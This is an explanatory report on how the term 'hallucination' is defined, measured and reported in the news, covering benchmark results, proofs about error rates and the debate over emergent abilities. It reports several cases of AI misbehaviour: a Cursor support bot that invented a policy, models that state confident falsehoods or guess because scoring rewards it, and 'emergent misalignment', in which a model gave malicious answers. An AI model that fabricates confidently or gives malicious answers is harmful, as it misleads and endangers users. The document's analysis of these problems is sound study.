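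News coverage used "hallucination" just as broadly. Maleki and colleagues list a CNN article about chatbots' tendency to make things up, and a *New York Times* test that asked three chatbots when the newspaper first reported on artificial intelligence and got plausible but wrong answers. A *Forbes* article on the same list used the word for people's unrealistic ideas about achieving human-level AI.

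By August 2023, accounts of the word's origin had become confused as well. AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, reported that the chatbot sense "has been attributed to" Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote about Microsoft's Bing chatbot that February. Meta's warning about BlenderBot 2 rules this out, because it came a year and a half before Roose wrote about Bing.

Cambridge Dictionary and Dictionary.com both chose "hallucinate" as their word of 2023, and Dictionary.com reported a 46% rise in searches for it. Cambridge added a sense for AI systems that produce false information. By that definition, the word could apply to a wrong sum or an outdated price, even if the system had no source text and expressed no particular confidence. The definition reasonably reflects how people speak, but it would be too broad for a researcher who needs to decide what to count.

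### What the audits found

Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a hallucination. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases and concluded that no formal, consistent definition existed. Even within machine translation, one paper described hallucinated output as fluent but inadequate, another as abnormal and unrelated to the source. The first description could include a translation that leaves out half of the original sentence, while the second suggests a complete breakdown. A few definitions also implied that models have minds. One referred to facts that the model "falsely believes to be correct", and another to a "distortion of perception".

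The audit's summaries of each field's definitions deserve less weight. The team used ChatGPT 3.5 to write them, and they are nearly interchangeable, with most about "factual accuracy" or "fidelity". The original list of definitions shows the disagreement much more clearly.

In a second audit, Venkit and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 papers on language technology and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), this audit also found that definitions had drifted and that researchers defined hallucination differently from how affected users experienced it. The share of papers that defined the term explicitly had fallen since 2021. About 40% of the researchers surveyed preferred the word "fabrication".

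Müller and colleagues' own work suggests that users may be less bothered by errors themselves than by answers that are hard to check or seem misleading. They had 193 people try to elicit false answers from chatbots, then rate them on a scale from −1 to +1. Factual accuracy averaged 0.34, ease of verifying sources 0.18, and honesty of presentation 0.09. These ratings are impressions from sessions designed to produce failures, and the team didn't check whether the answers were true.

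The most recent audit shows that the disagreement persists. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examines 91 papers on text models from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title, and sorts their definitions into four groups. The last three columns below apply each definition to an invented example.

| Definition of hallucination | Share of papers | False answer, stated flatly | False answer after "I'm not sure, but" | True fact added to a summary |
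|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Confident factual error | 35% | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Unfaithful to the source | 21% | Depends on the source | Depends on the source | Counts |
| Contradiction within one response | 4% | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

If a developer trains a model to express doubt without otherwise changing its answers, its hallucination rate drops by the second definition but stays the same by the first. A company could truthfully announce an improvement that another team's test wouldn't detect.

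Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 lead authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small, but a few different answers would not close that gap. The team was about to propose new definitions based on the distinction, but the respondents answered before they saw the proposal.

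### How executives use the word

Company statements from 2023 mostly present hallucination as a problem that engineers are working on. Maleki and colleagues note that press articles about hallucination relied heavily on interviews with the heads of large technology companies, who discussed how they would prevent it. A Google executive called reducing it a "fundamental" task for the company's Gemini models. In May 2023, OpenAI used the word for "a tendency to invent facts in moments of uncertainty", but also for "a model's logical mistakes". The second use includes faulty steps in a calculation, which have little to do with missing facts.

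Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also defended hallucination that year, arguing that much of the value of these systems has to do with their ability to hallucinate. His point is sensible, because the process that lets a model write a new story or suggest an unfamiliar idea can also produce a court case that never happened. A model that could only repeat stored text would be much less useful.

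But a short story is not a hallucination as the researchers in the audits meant the word, because nobody presents it as fact. Altman's remark stretches the word to cover all new material a model produces, which is closer to how Baker and Kanade used it. A model could invent freely when asked for fiction and decline to guess when asked for a citation, so fewer false answers would not necessarily mean less creativity, though the remark could leave a listener thinking they would.

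Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later suggested that models hallucinate less than humans. This comparison makes sense only if "hallucination" also covers ordinary human mistakes, and checking it would require a test in which people and models answer the same questions.

### Did the industry choose the word as an excuse?

The writer Naomi Klein has argued that the "architects and boosters of generative AI have settled on" the term "hallucinate" for their machines' errors. In Klein's view, the word also supports the industry's favorite myth, because only something with a mind can hallucinate. Pearson found the argument so satisfying that it seemed to need checking. To Pearson, it and similar criticisms implied that developers adopted the term because it helped mystify the public.

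The early papers don't support the story that the word began as an industry excuse. Tait, Mjolsness, and Baker and Kanade were writing decades before anyone sold a chatbot based on a large language model. Tait used the word to say that a system wasn't robust, which would make it a strange choice of excuse. Others had traced the word to Karpathy's post and the 2018 translation paper, which look more suspicious because of their links to OpenAI and Google. Pearson is openly hostile to the industry's marketing, so this evidence goes against a conclusion Pearson would have liked to reach.

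A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Klein wrote that the industry had "settled on" the word, which could be true no matter who first used it. Companies might have kept an old research term because it suited them, or simply because their researchers already used it and journalists had heard it from those researchers. Old papers can't show which happened. Internal records of a company choosing between "hallucination" and a blunter word would be much better evidence.

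Meta's product warnings can inform users and protect the company at the same time. A warning that a chatbot makes confident false statements discloses a serious defect, but it may also make that defect sound like a familiar property of the technology.

Other critics are more concerned with the word's effects than with anyone's motives. In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that the term makes a predictable error sound mysterious, encourages people to imagine a human-like mind, and shifts blame from the developer to the software. These effects are plausible, but the article offers no evidence that readers respond this way.

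Marwala also overstates the problem in the other direction, writing that such a system "lacks an inherent mechanism for saying 'I don't know'" and always provides an answer. The failure is less fixed than that, since gpt-5-thinking-mini, from the same year, declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions.

### The case for "bullshit"

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu object to "hallucination" because it implies that a model normally reports reality and occasionally slips. As Pearson explains, they prefer "bullshit", in the sense of language meant to sound right without regard for the truth. On this view, a chatbot produces true and false answers the same way, by generating text that sounds convincing, so a special word for the false ones is misleading.

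The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a similar argument in 2024. They drew on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which distinguishes a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is, from a liar, who knows it and tries to hide it. They argue that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". In their view, a model isn't trying to perceive the world, so it can't misperceive it as a hallucinating person does.

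The argument fits pre-training well but finished models less well, because post-training can reward correct answers. Müller and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported finding circuits inside Claude that make it decline questions by default and switch off when it has enough information to answer. Some false answers occurred when Claude recognized a name and the circuits switched off, even though it knew little about the person.

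A defender of the term "bullshit" could reply that declining to answer is just another behavior that training rewarded and shows no concern for truth. The disagreement depends on what "indifferent" means. No test result can refute the claim that a model is indifferent if the word means that it lacks a person's reasons for caring about the truth. But these findings count against the claim if it means that whether a statement is true makes no difference to what the model produces.

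If all of a model's output is bullshit, the term also doesn't distinguish its correct answers from its false ones, and a user choosing between two models needs that distinction.

Pearson suggests returning to the image-processing sense instead, so that everything a model generates counts as hallucinated and some of it happens to be useful. Altman also treats true and false output as products of one process, but he offers this as a reason to value the systems, while Pearson offers it as a reason to distrust them.

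### "Confabulation" and stigma

Clinicians have raised a different objection. Østergaard and a colleague argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that "hallucination" is a misnomer, because AI systems have no sensory perception and their errors come from data and prompts. They also argued that the term is stigmatizing, because it associates software errors with a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia.

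In August 2023, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published an exchange of letters about alternatives to "hallucination", which AuntMinnie reported. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton recommended "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false memories without intending to deceive. An AI citing a reference that doesn't exist would be an example. The internist Teva Brender, whose article had prompted Thornton's letter, agreed that doctors should abandon "hallucination" but doubted that "confabulation" was much better. Saying that something doesn't intend to deceive suggests that it could have intentions, so the word may also humanize the software.

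"Confabulation" may not remove the stigma either. Doctors associate it with brain damage and dementia, and Maleki and colleagues note that both "confabulation" and "delusion" are connected to mental health conditions. They prefer "fact fabrication" for invented statements and "hasty generalization" for conclusions that go beyond the data. "Fabrication" avoids the medical association, but people also use it for deliberate dishonesty, as when a scientist makes up results.

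Kim and colleagues give "confabulation" a narrower technical meaning. They keep "hallucination" as the general term for confident errors, then put the question to the model again with different wording, instructions and settings, without adding any hints. The result determines the label:

- If the model ever answers correctly, the original error was a **semantic illusion**. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah.
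- If it never answers correctly but admits uncertainty at least once, they record **expressed uncertainty**, which they don't count as hallucination.
- If it gives a confident wrong answer every time, the error is a **confabulation**, probably because the model never learned the fact or can't retrieve it.

The distinction is useful in practice because, in the team's tests, existing methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. A developer might fix a semantic illusion by changing the prompt, but a confabulation probably requires new information. The labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings, so the test doesn't take much computation. But the model might have answered some of the questions labeled as confabulations correctly after another rewording, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on how much the model can't retrieve.

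The rules sometimes give strange results. Suppose a model confidently gives someone the wrong birthday, gets it wrong again on nine rewordings of the question, and answers "I don't know" on the tenth. Kim and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, even though the model's first answer was confident and false. And if a model first answers "I don't know" but then answers a reworded question correctly, this is a semantic illusion under their formal definition, even if the model never stated anything false.

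Other researchers use "confabulation" differently. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a detection method that involves asking a model the same question several times and flagging likely confabulations when the answers differ in meaning. Müller and colleagues note that methods like this miss errors a model makes consistently. If a chatbot gives the same wrong date every time, Kim's team could consider it a clear case of confabulation, but Farquhar's method could miss it entirely. NIST, the US standards body, uses the word more broadly than either group, for false content that a system states confidently.

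## Hallucination rates and the claim that errors are inevitable

News reports turned two results that OpenAI published in 2025 into sweeping claims about hallucination. One was that newer AI models hallucinate more than older ones, which was true of some models on some tests. The other was that OpenAI had admitted hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, although its researchers had written that they are not.

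### The PersonQA results

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), released on April 16, 2025, compares the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with an earlier one, o1, on two tests meant to elicit hallucinations. PersonQA has questions on publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions on many subjects.

OpenAI gave an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each model, and the two don't always add up to 100%. The last two columns below assume that the models declined to answer the remaining questions, though OpenAI doesn't say this.

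| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

On PersonQA, o3 was wrong twice as often as o1, but it also got more questions right. OpenAI said this was because o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, but that the cause needed more research. It had expected o4-mini to do poorly because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

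Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) quotes a similar defense from Sanders, an interviewee who wants people to use AI more. Sanders said o3 would hallucinate more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate".

Answering more questions explains only part of the increase in wrong answers. o3 answered 92 of every 100 questions. At o1's error rate per answer, about 23 of those answers would have been wrong, but 33 were. The additional questions were probably harder, though, since o1 had declined many of them, so the higher error rate doesn't show that o3 did worse on the questions both models answered.

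### From one test to a trend

The first reports stayed fairly close to the system card. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* named PersonQA and gave the rates for all three models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the change from 16% to 33% deserved "dozens of headlines". Without the questions, outsiders couldn't tell how obscure the people in them were.

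On May 5, *The New York Times* made the claim much broader with the headline "A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse". New Savanna's *Hallucinations on the rise among more powerful AIs* (2025) quotes the article's opening, which reported that reasoning systems from companies like OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were "generating more errors, not fewer". OpenAI's tests covered only its own models, so they can't support the claim about Google and DeepSeek.

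*AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), as syndicated in The Star, opens with a real failure. A support bot for the programming tool Cursor told customers about a policy that didn't exist, and some of them canceled their accounts. This shows why hallucinations matter, but one incident can't show that they are becoming more common.

A week later, Newser's *A Big Problem for AI* (2025) summarized the *Times* article and stated that bots were making more mistakes "than ever".

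OpenAI's earlier figures contradict that version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-4o got 62% of SimpleQA questions wrong and GPT-4.5 got 37% wrong. Both models are older than o3 and had no reasoning training. o3 got 51% wrong, which is better than GPT-4o but worse than GPT-4.5.

The most alarming number in the coverage appears in IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025), which repeats a line from the *Times* that newer systems had hallucination rates "as high as 79%" on one test. That matches o4-mini's result on SimpleQA. But o3-mini, the previous small reasoning model, had a rate of 80%, so the rate barely changed between the two.

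Reasoning training doesn't always lead to more guessing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer questions more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models might use their reasoning to recognize when they didn't know an answer.

Reasoning can also correct some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

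Test conditions matter even more than the choice of model. OpenAI ran SimpleQA without web browsing. When it later turned browsing on and used three other factuality tests, it recorded hallucination rates of 5.7% or lower for all five models it compared, including o3 and o4-mini. The questions also differed, so browsing doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, someone who read "79%" and then used a chatbot with web search would have expected far too many errors.

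### Two ways to count the same errors

SimpleQA results also show how much a hallucination rate depends on whether it is calculated over all questions or only those the model attempted. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini. The newer model's error rate was about two thirds lower over all questions (26% against 75%), but only a little over a quarter lower over the questions each model attempted (54% against 76%).

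The rate over all questions predicts how many false answers a user will get from a set of questions. The rate over attempted questions is more useful to someone who has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it.

A later experiment shows where the improvement came from. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

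| Instruction | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about scoring | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| Make your best guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

When both models had to guess, they performed almost identically. GPT-5-mini's advantage came almost entirely from declining questions it would probably have answered wrongly. This helps users who would rather have no answer than a false one, but a reader who hears "fewer hallucinations" might assume the newer model has learned more facts.

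### Why pre-training produces errors

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of a base model, meaning one that has gone through pre-training but not post-training. They do this by turning the model into a judge of whether statements are valid:

1. Divide all plausible statements on a subject into valid statements and errors. Assume that the training text contains no errors.
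2. Create a test for the judge. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors chosen at random.
3. Let E be the number of possible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it.
4. Count the errors that the judge accepts. The model gives each of them a fairly high probability, so it will tend to write them.
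5. Count the valid statements that the judge rejects. In a well-fitted model, low-probability statements make up the same share of the output as of the training text. Valid statements can't fill that share if each has a probability of at most 1/E, so errors fill the rest.

Together, these steps give the following inequality, where V is the number of valid statements:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

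The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Here, calibration only requires that statements above the 1/E threshold be as common in the model's output as in the training text. Pre-training pushes δ toward zero because correcting a mismatch would improve the model's predictions of the training text.

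A single birthday shows how the inequality works. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model that has never seen the birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the judge is wrong 50% of the time. Twice 50%, minus 1/364, is 99.7%, which is also how often a model that picks a date at random is wrong.

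To extend this to many birthdays, the researchers estimate how many are missing from the training text. They use a method from Alan Turing that estimates the share of unseen cases from the share that appear exactly once. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 20% figure is an approximation for large datasets. With N training examples, the theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from it, along with a small term for the number of wrong dates and another for miscalibration. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and 8% with a million.

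The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on publishers' pages and in other people's references, yet models are known for inventing citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models represent this kind of information poorly, as they do the letters in a word.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for an answer containing factual errors.

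Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1 point, and above 75% when it is 3 points. The researchers propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust how often it declines.

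The penalty for errors also determines which model scores higher on PersonQA: o3 does if the penalty is less than about 0.7 points per error, and otherwise o1 does. The claim that o3 was a step backward therefore depends on penalizing errors fairly heavily.

The 2026 paper tests whether the usual scoring discourages a simple safeguard. Four leading models responded to each SimpleQA question twice and gave a final answer only if the two responses agreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions, but accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

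### What OpenAI's researchers said about inevitability

News coverage of the 2025 paper soon went beyond the paper's claims. In the TechCrunch article *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, Ha (2025) quoted OpenAI's description of hallucinations as "a fundamental challenge for all large language models", then added that hallucinations would never be completely eliminated. On September 18, Computerworld ran the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws".

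The claim then spread to educational material. IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university research guide, states that "we now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable" and cites both the paper and the Computerworld article.

In OpenAI's blog post, Kalai and colleagues had listed "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and replied, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." One section of the paper is headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". The word "admits" made the error more persuasive because it suggested that OpenAI had conceded something against its interests.

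A model can avoid hallucinating by declining the questions it would otherwise get wrong, though its accuracy will then be below 100%. The belief that hallucinations are inevitable is an understandable mistake, since the researchers proved that calibrated base models must make errors. They also wrote that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

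The researchers' counterexample is a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can do much less than a working chatbot, and few people would find it useful. It disproves the claim that hallucinations are strictly inevitable, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a broadly useful model that avoids them.

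The models tested in the 2026 experiment fell far short of that goal. The researchers told them that declining to answer would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer in one condition and 90% in another. Without the safeguard, all four models gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Earlier proofs and their assumptions

Other researchers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable, but their proofs rely on assumptions that the headlines left out.

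Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who also worked on the OpenAI paper, made the earlier argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The result applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the result also assumes that the model writes statements without a prompt, and that a statement counts as a fact only if it could come from the same source as the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement that doesn't appear in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

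The 2025 proof removes some of these limits by including prompts and treating "I don't know" as a valid response, but it still applies only to calibrated models.

Kalai and colleagues cite a second group of proofs, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, about models that generalize beyond their training data. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output, so it can avoid errors by giving up some of that range.

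Xu and colleagues made another argument in 2024, based on the limits of computation. No program can learn every computable function, so a model that has to answer every possible question will get some wrong. The conclusion depends on that requirement to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message that no practical program can decode. A model can't reliably answer questions about the message's contents, but it can respond "I don't know."

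None of these proofs predicts how often a current chatbot will be wrong, since they are consistent with one error in every three answers or one in a billion.

### Do models hallucinate less than people?

Retelling can also make hallucination sound less serious. At a press briefing in May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that hallucinations wouldn't prevent AI from reaching human-level intelligence. *Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans*, Lifeboat Foundation's repost of TechCrunch's report, includes his full remark, but its headline omits his qualifications. Amodei said that "it really depends how you measure it", and that he suspected models probably hallucinate less than people, though in more surprising ways.

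Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Amodei made the claim at two events and limited it to well-defined factual settings, but the headline omits that limit. Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* presents the claim as a statement by the company, but warns that it would be difficult to confirm.

The result of a test comparing people with models would depend heavily on its design. One SimpleQA question asks in which years Antonio de Padua María Severino López de Santa Anna y Pérez de Lebrón was vice president. Most people without a search engine would probably say they didn't know. Over all the questions, they could easily have a lower error rate than a leading model while answering almost none correctly. Historians, or people who had to guess, would produce very different results.

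A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions, the same access to search and the same penalty for errors. Researchers would also have to decide which people to compare the models with, such as doctors on medical questions or random adults on general ones. Following Amodei's point about surprising errors, researchers could also measure how often readers notice the mistakes. A model could make fewer errors than a person and still cause more harm if its errors were harder to spot.

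### Error rates in 2026

The most detailed recent SimpleQA figures come from the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, who queried the four models in February 2026. They published each model's accuracy and its score with one point deducted per error, and the other columns in the table are calculated from those two numbers. The table shows the results without the safeguard or any instructions about scoring.

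| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar error rates across all questions, but Gemini was much more likely to be right when it answered. GPT-5 gave about twice as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini, even though its answers were more reliable, because it declined far fewer questions. The researchers used default settings and caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison between models. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be too high for the best systems in December 2026.

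Rates on everyday requests are much lower. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports OpenAI's results on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web search checked the responses. It found that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Because a long response contains many claims, even a low error rate per claim can leave a noticeable share of responses with an error.

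The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The share of responses with a major error was 34% lower than with GPT-5.1 Thinking but only 21% lower than with GPT-5 Thinking, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than the model it replaced. The new rate of 5.8% still amounts to about one response in 17 with a major error.

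## How emergence went from a scaling curve to a story of self-taught skills

In 2022, researchers called an ability "emergent" if its test scores stayed flat as models grew, then rose. In April 2023, an American news program applied the word to AI systems that were "teaching themselves skills". Within a month, other outlets were reporting that emergent abilities were only a mirage. In 2025, researchers coined "emergent misalignment" to describe how a model trained on insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

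### The original curves

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities. One was answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

Another was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that an ability will never appear, which matters for safety because a dangerous ability could have a flat curve too.

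Wei and colleagues called these abilities unpredictable in two senses. Nobody could have forecast them by extending the curve for smaller models, and pre-training didn't explicitly include the tasks. Many later accounts kept only the second.

The team also knew that scoring might partly explain the jumps. On six of the tests, they measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer, and found that it was already improving among small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers to get partly right.

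### How a score can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* gave scoring a much larger role. Their argument starts from the observation that next-token prediction improves smoothly as models in a family get larger.

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

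| Chance that each token is right | Tokens right out of 10, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model's per-token accuracy improves from 0.5 to 0.8, it gets three more tokens right per ten-token answer on average, but its score rises only from 0.1% to 11%. At 0.95, the score reaches 60%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that one model couldn't do the task and the next one could. The researchers acknowledge that errors in real answers aren't independent, so the formula is an approximation.

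Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5, a model has a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which makes a weak ability look like no ability. Comparing only a few models also exaggerates it. The four GPT-3 models available to the team had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any improvement between the two largest would look like a single step.

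Multiple-choice tests can also produce a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's underlying score changes smoothly but the test only measures how often that score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 34% and a wrong option 36%, and a larger model reverses the two. The grade for that question goes from 0 to 1, although each probability moved by only two points. If many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, the average grade will jump as well.

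Schaeffer and his co-authors tested their explanation by having the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, the ability to produce four- and five-digit results seemed to appear suddenly. They then rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and found that the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

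Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which Wei's team had drawn many examples. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence on any test. Exact match and the all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. They note that BIG-Bench often scores the same test in several ways, which suggests that the share is not just a result of how many tests use those two metrics.

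They found stronger evidence in the outputs of Google's LaMDA models. Abilities that appeared suddenly under multiple-choice grading improved smoothly under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The team also created jumps deliberately by giving image classifiers credit only for labeling every picture in a set correctly, which made a smooth improvement look like an emergent ability.

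"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reached a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest. The researchers wrote that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and that the paper shouldn't be read as claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. They also couldn't test PaLM and several other models with claimed emergent abilities, because the developers hadn't given outsiders access to those models.

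### The jumps that remain

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* includes replies from other researchers. Wei argued that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. This is reasonable, because a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said the abilities are still unpredictable in one sense, because the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that jumps also occur with continuous metrics, which give partial credit.

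Later experiments support Tamkin. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same collection of text. They compared the models by pre-training loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rather than by size.

On eight of the twelve tests Du and colleagues used, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and a set of math word problems, it stayed at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The threshold remained even when the team scored MMLU and a Chinese exam with a continuous metric, the probability that the model assigned to the right option. The Brier score was less clear-cut because it also improved before the threshold, although the team argues that a better Brier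 score doesn't always mean better performance.

This result supports the idea of a threshold but not the popular image of a leap, because performance rose gradually once loss fell below 2.2. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss, so a small model trained on enough text might reach the threshold before a larger one trained on less.

More abrupt changes can occur during the training of a single model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small open Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used ten models of each size, each trained from different random starting values.

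One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model. The timing varied randomly between training runs. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did.

The team also found part of the mechanism. A network's attention heads control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump on the version from just before it, and recovered most of the improvement. The metric can't explain this jump, because the probability itself rose abruptly and the network had changed internally. But the tasks were simple, the models were tiny by current standards, and the main results rest on a single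 example of each task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Neither "AI suddenly gains new abilities" nor "emergent abilities are a mirage" is an accurate summary of that evidence.

### The Bengali story

On April 16, 2023, CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast interviews with several Google executives. In the transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley calls emergent properties the "most mysterious" of the issues they discussed. His example is a Google program that adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

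James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then says the program "can now translate all of Bengali" after very little prompting in the language. Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, adds that researchers call one aspect of AI a "black box" because they don't fully understand it.

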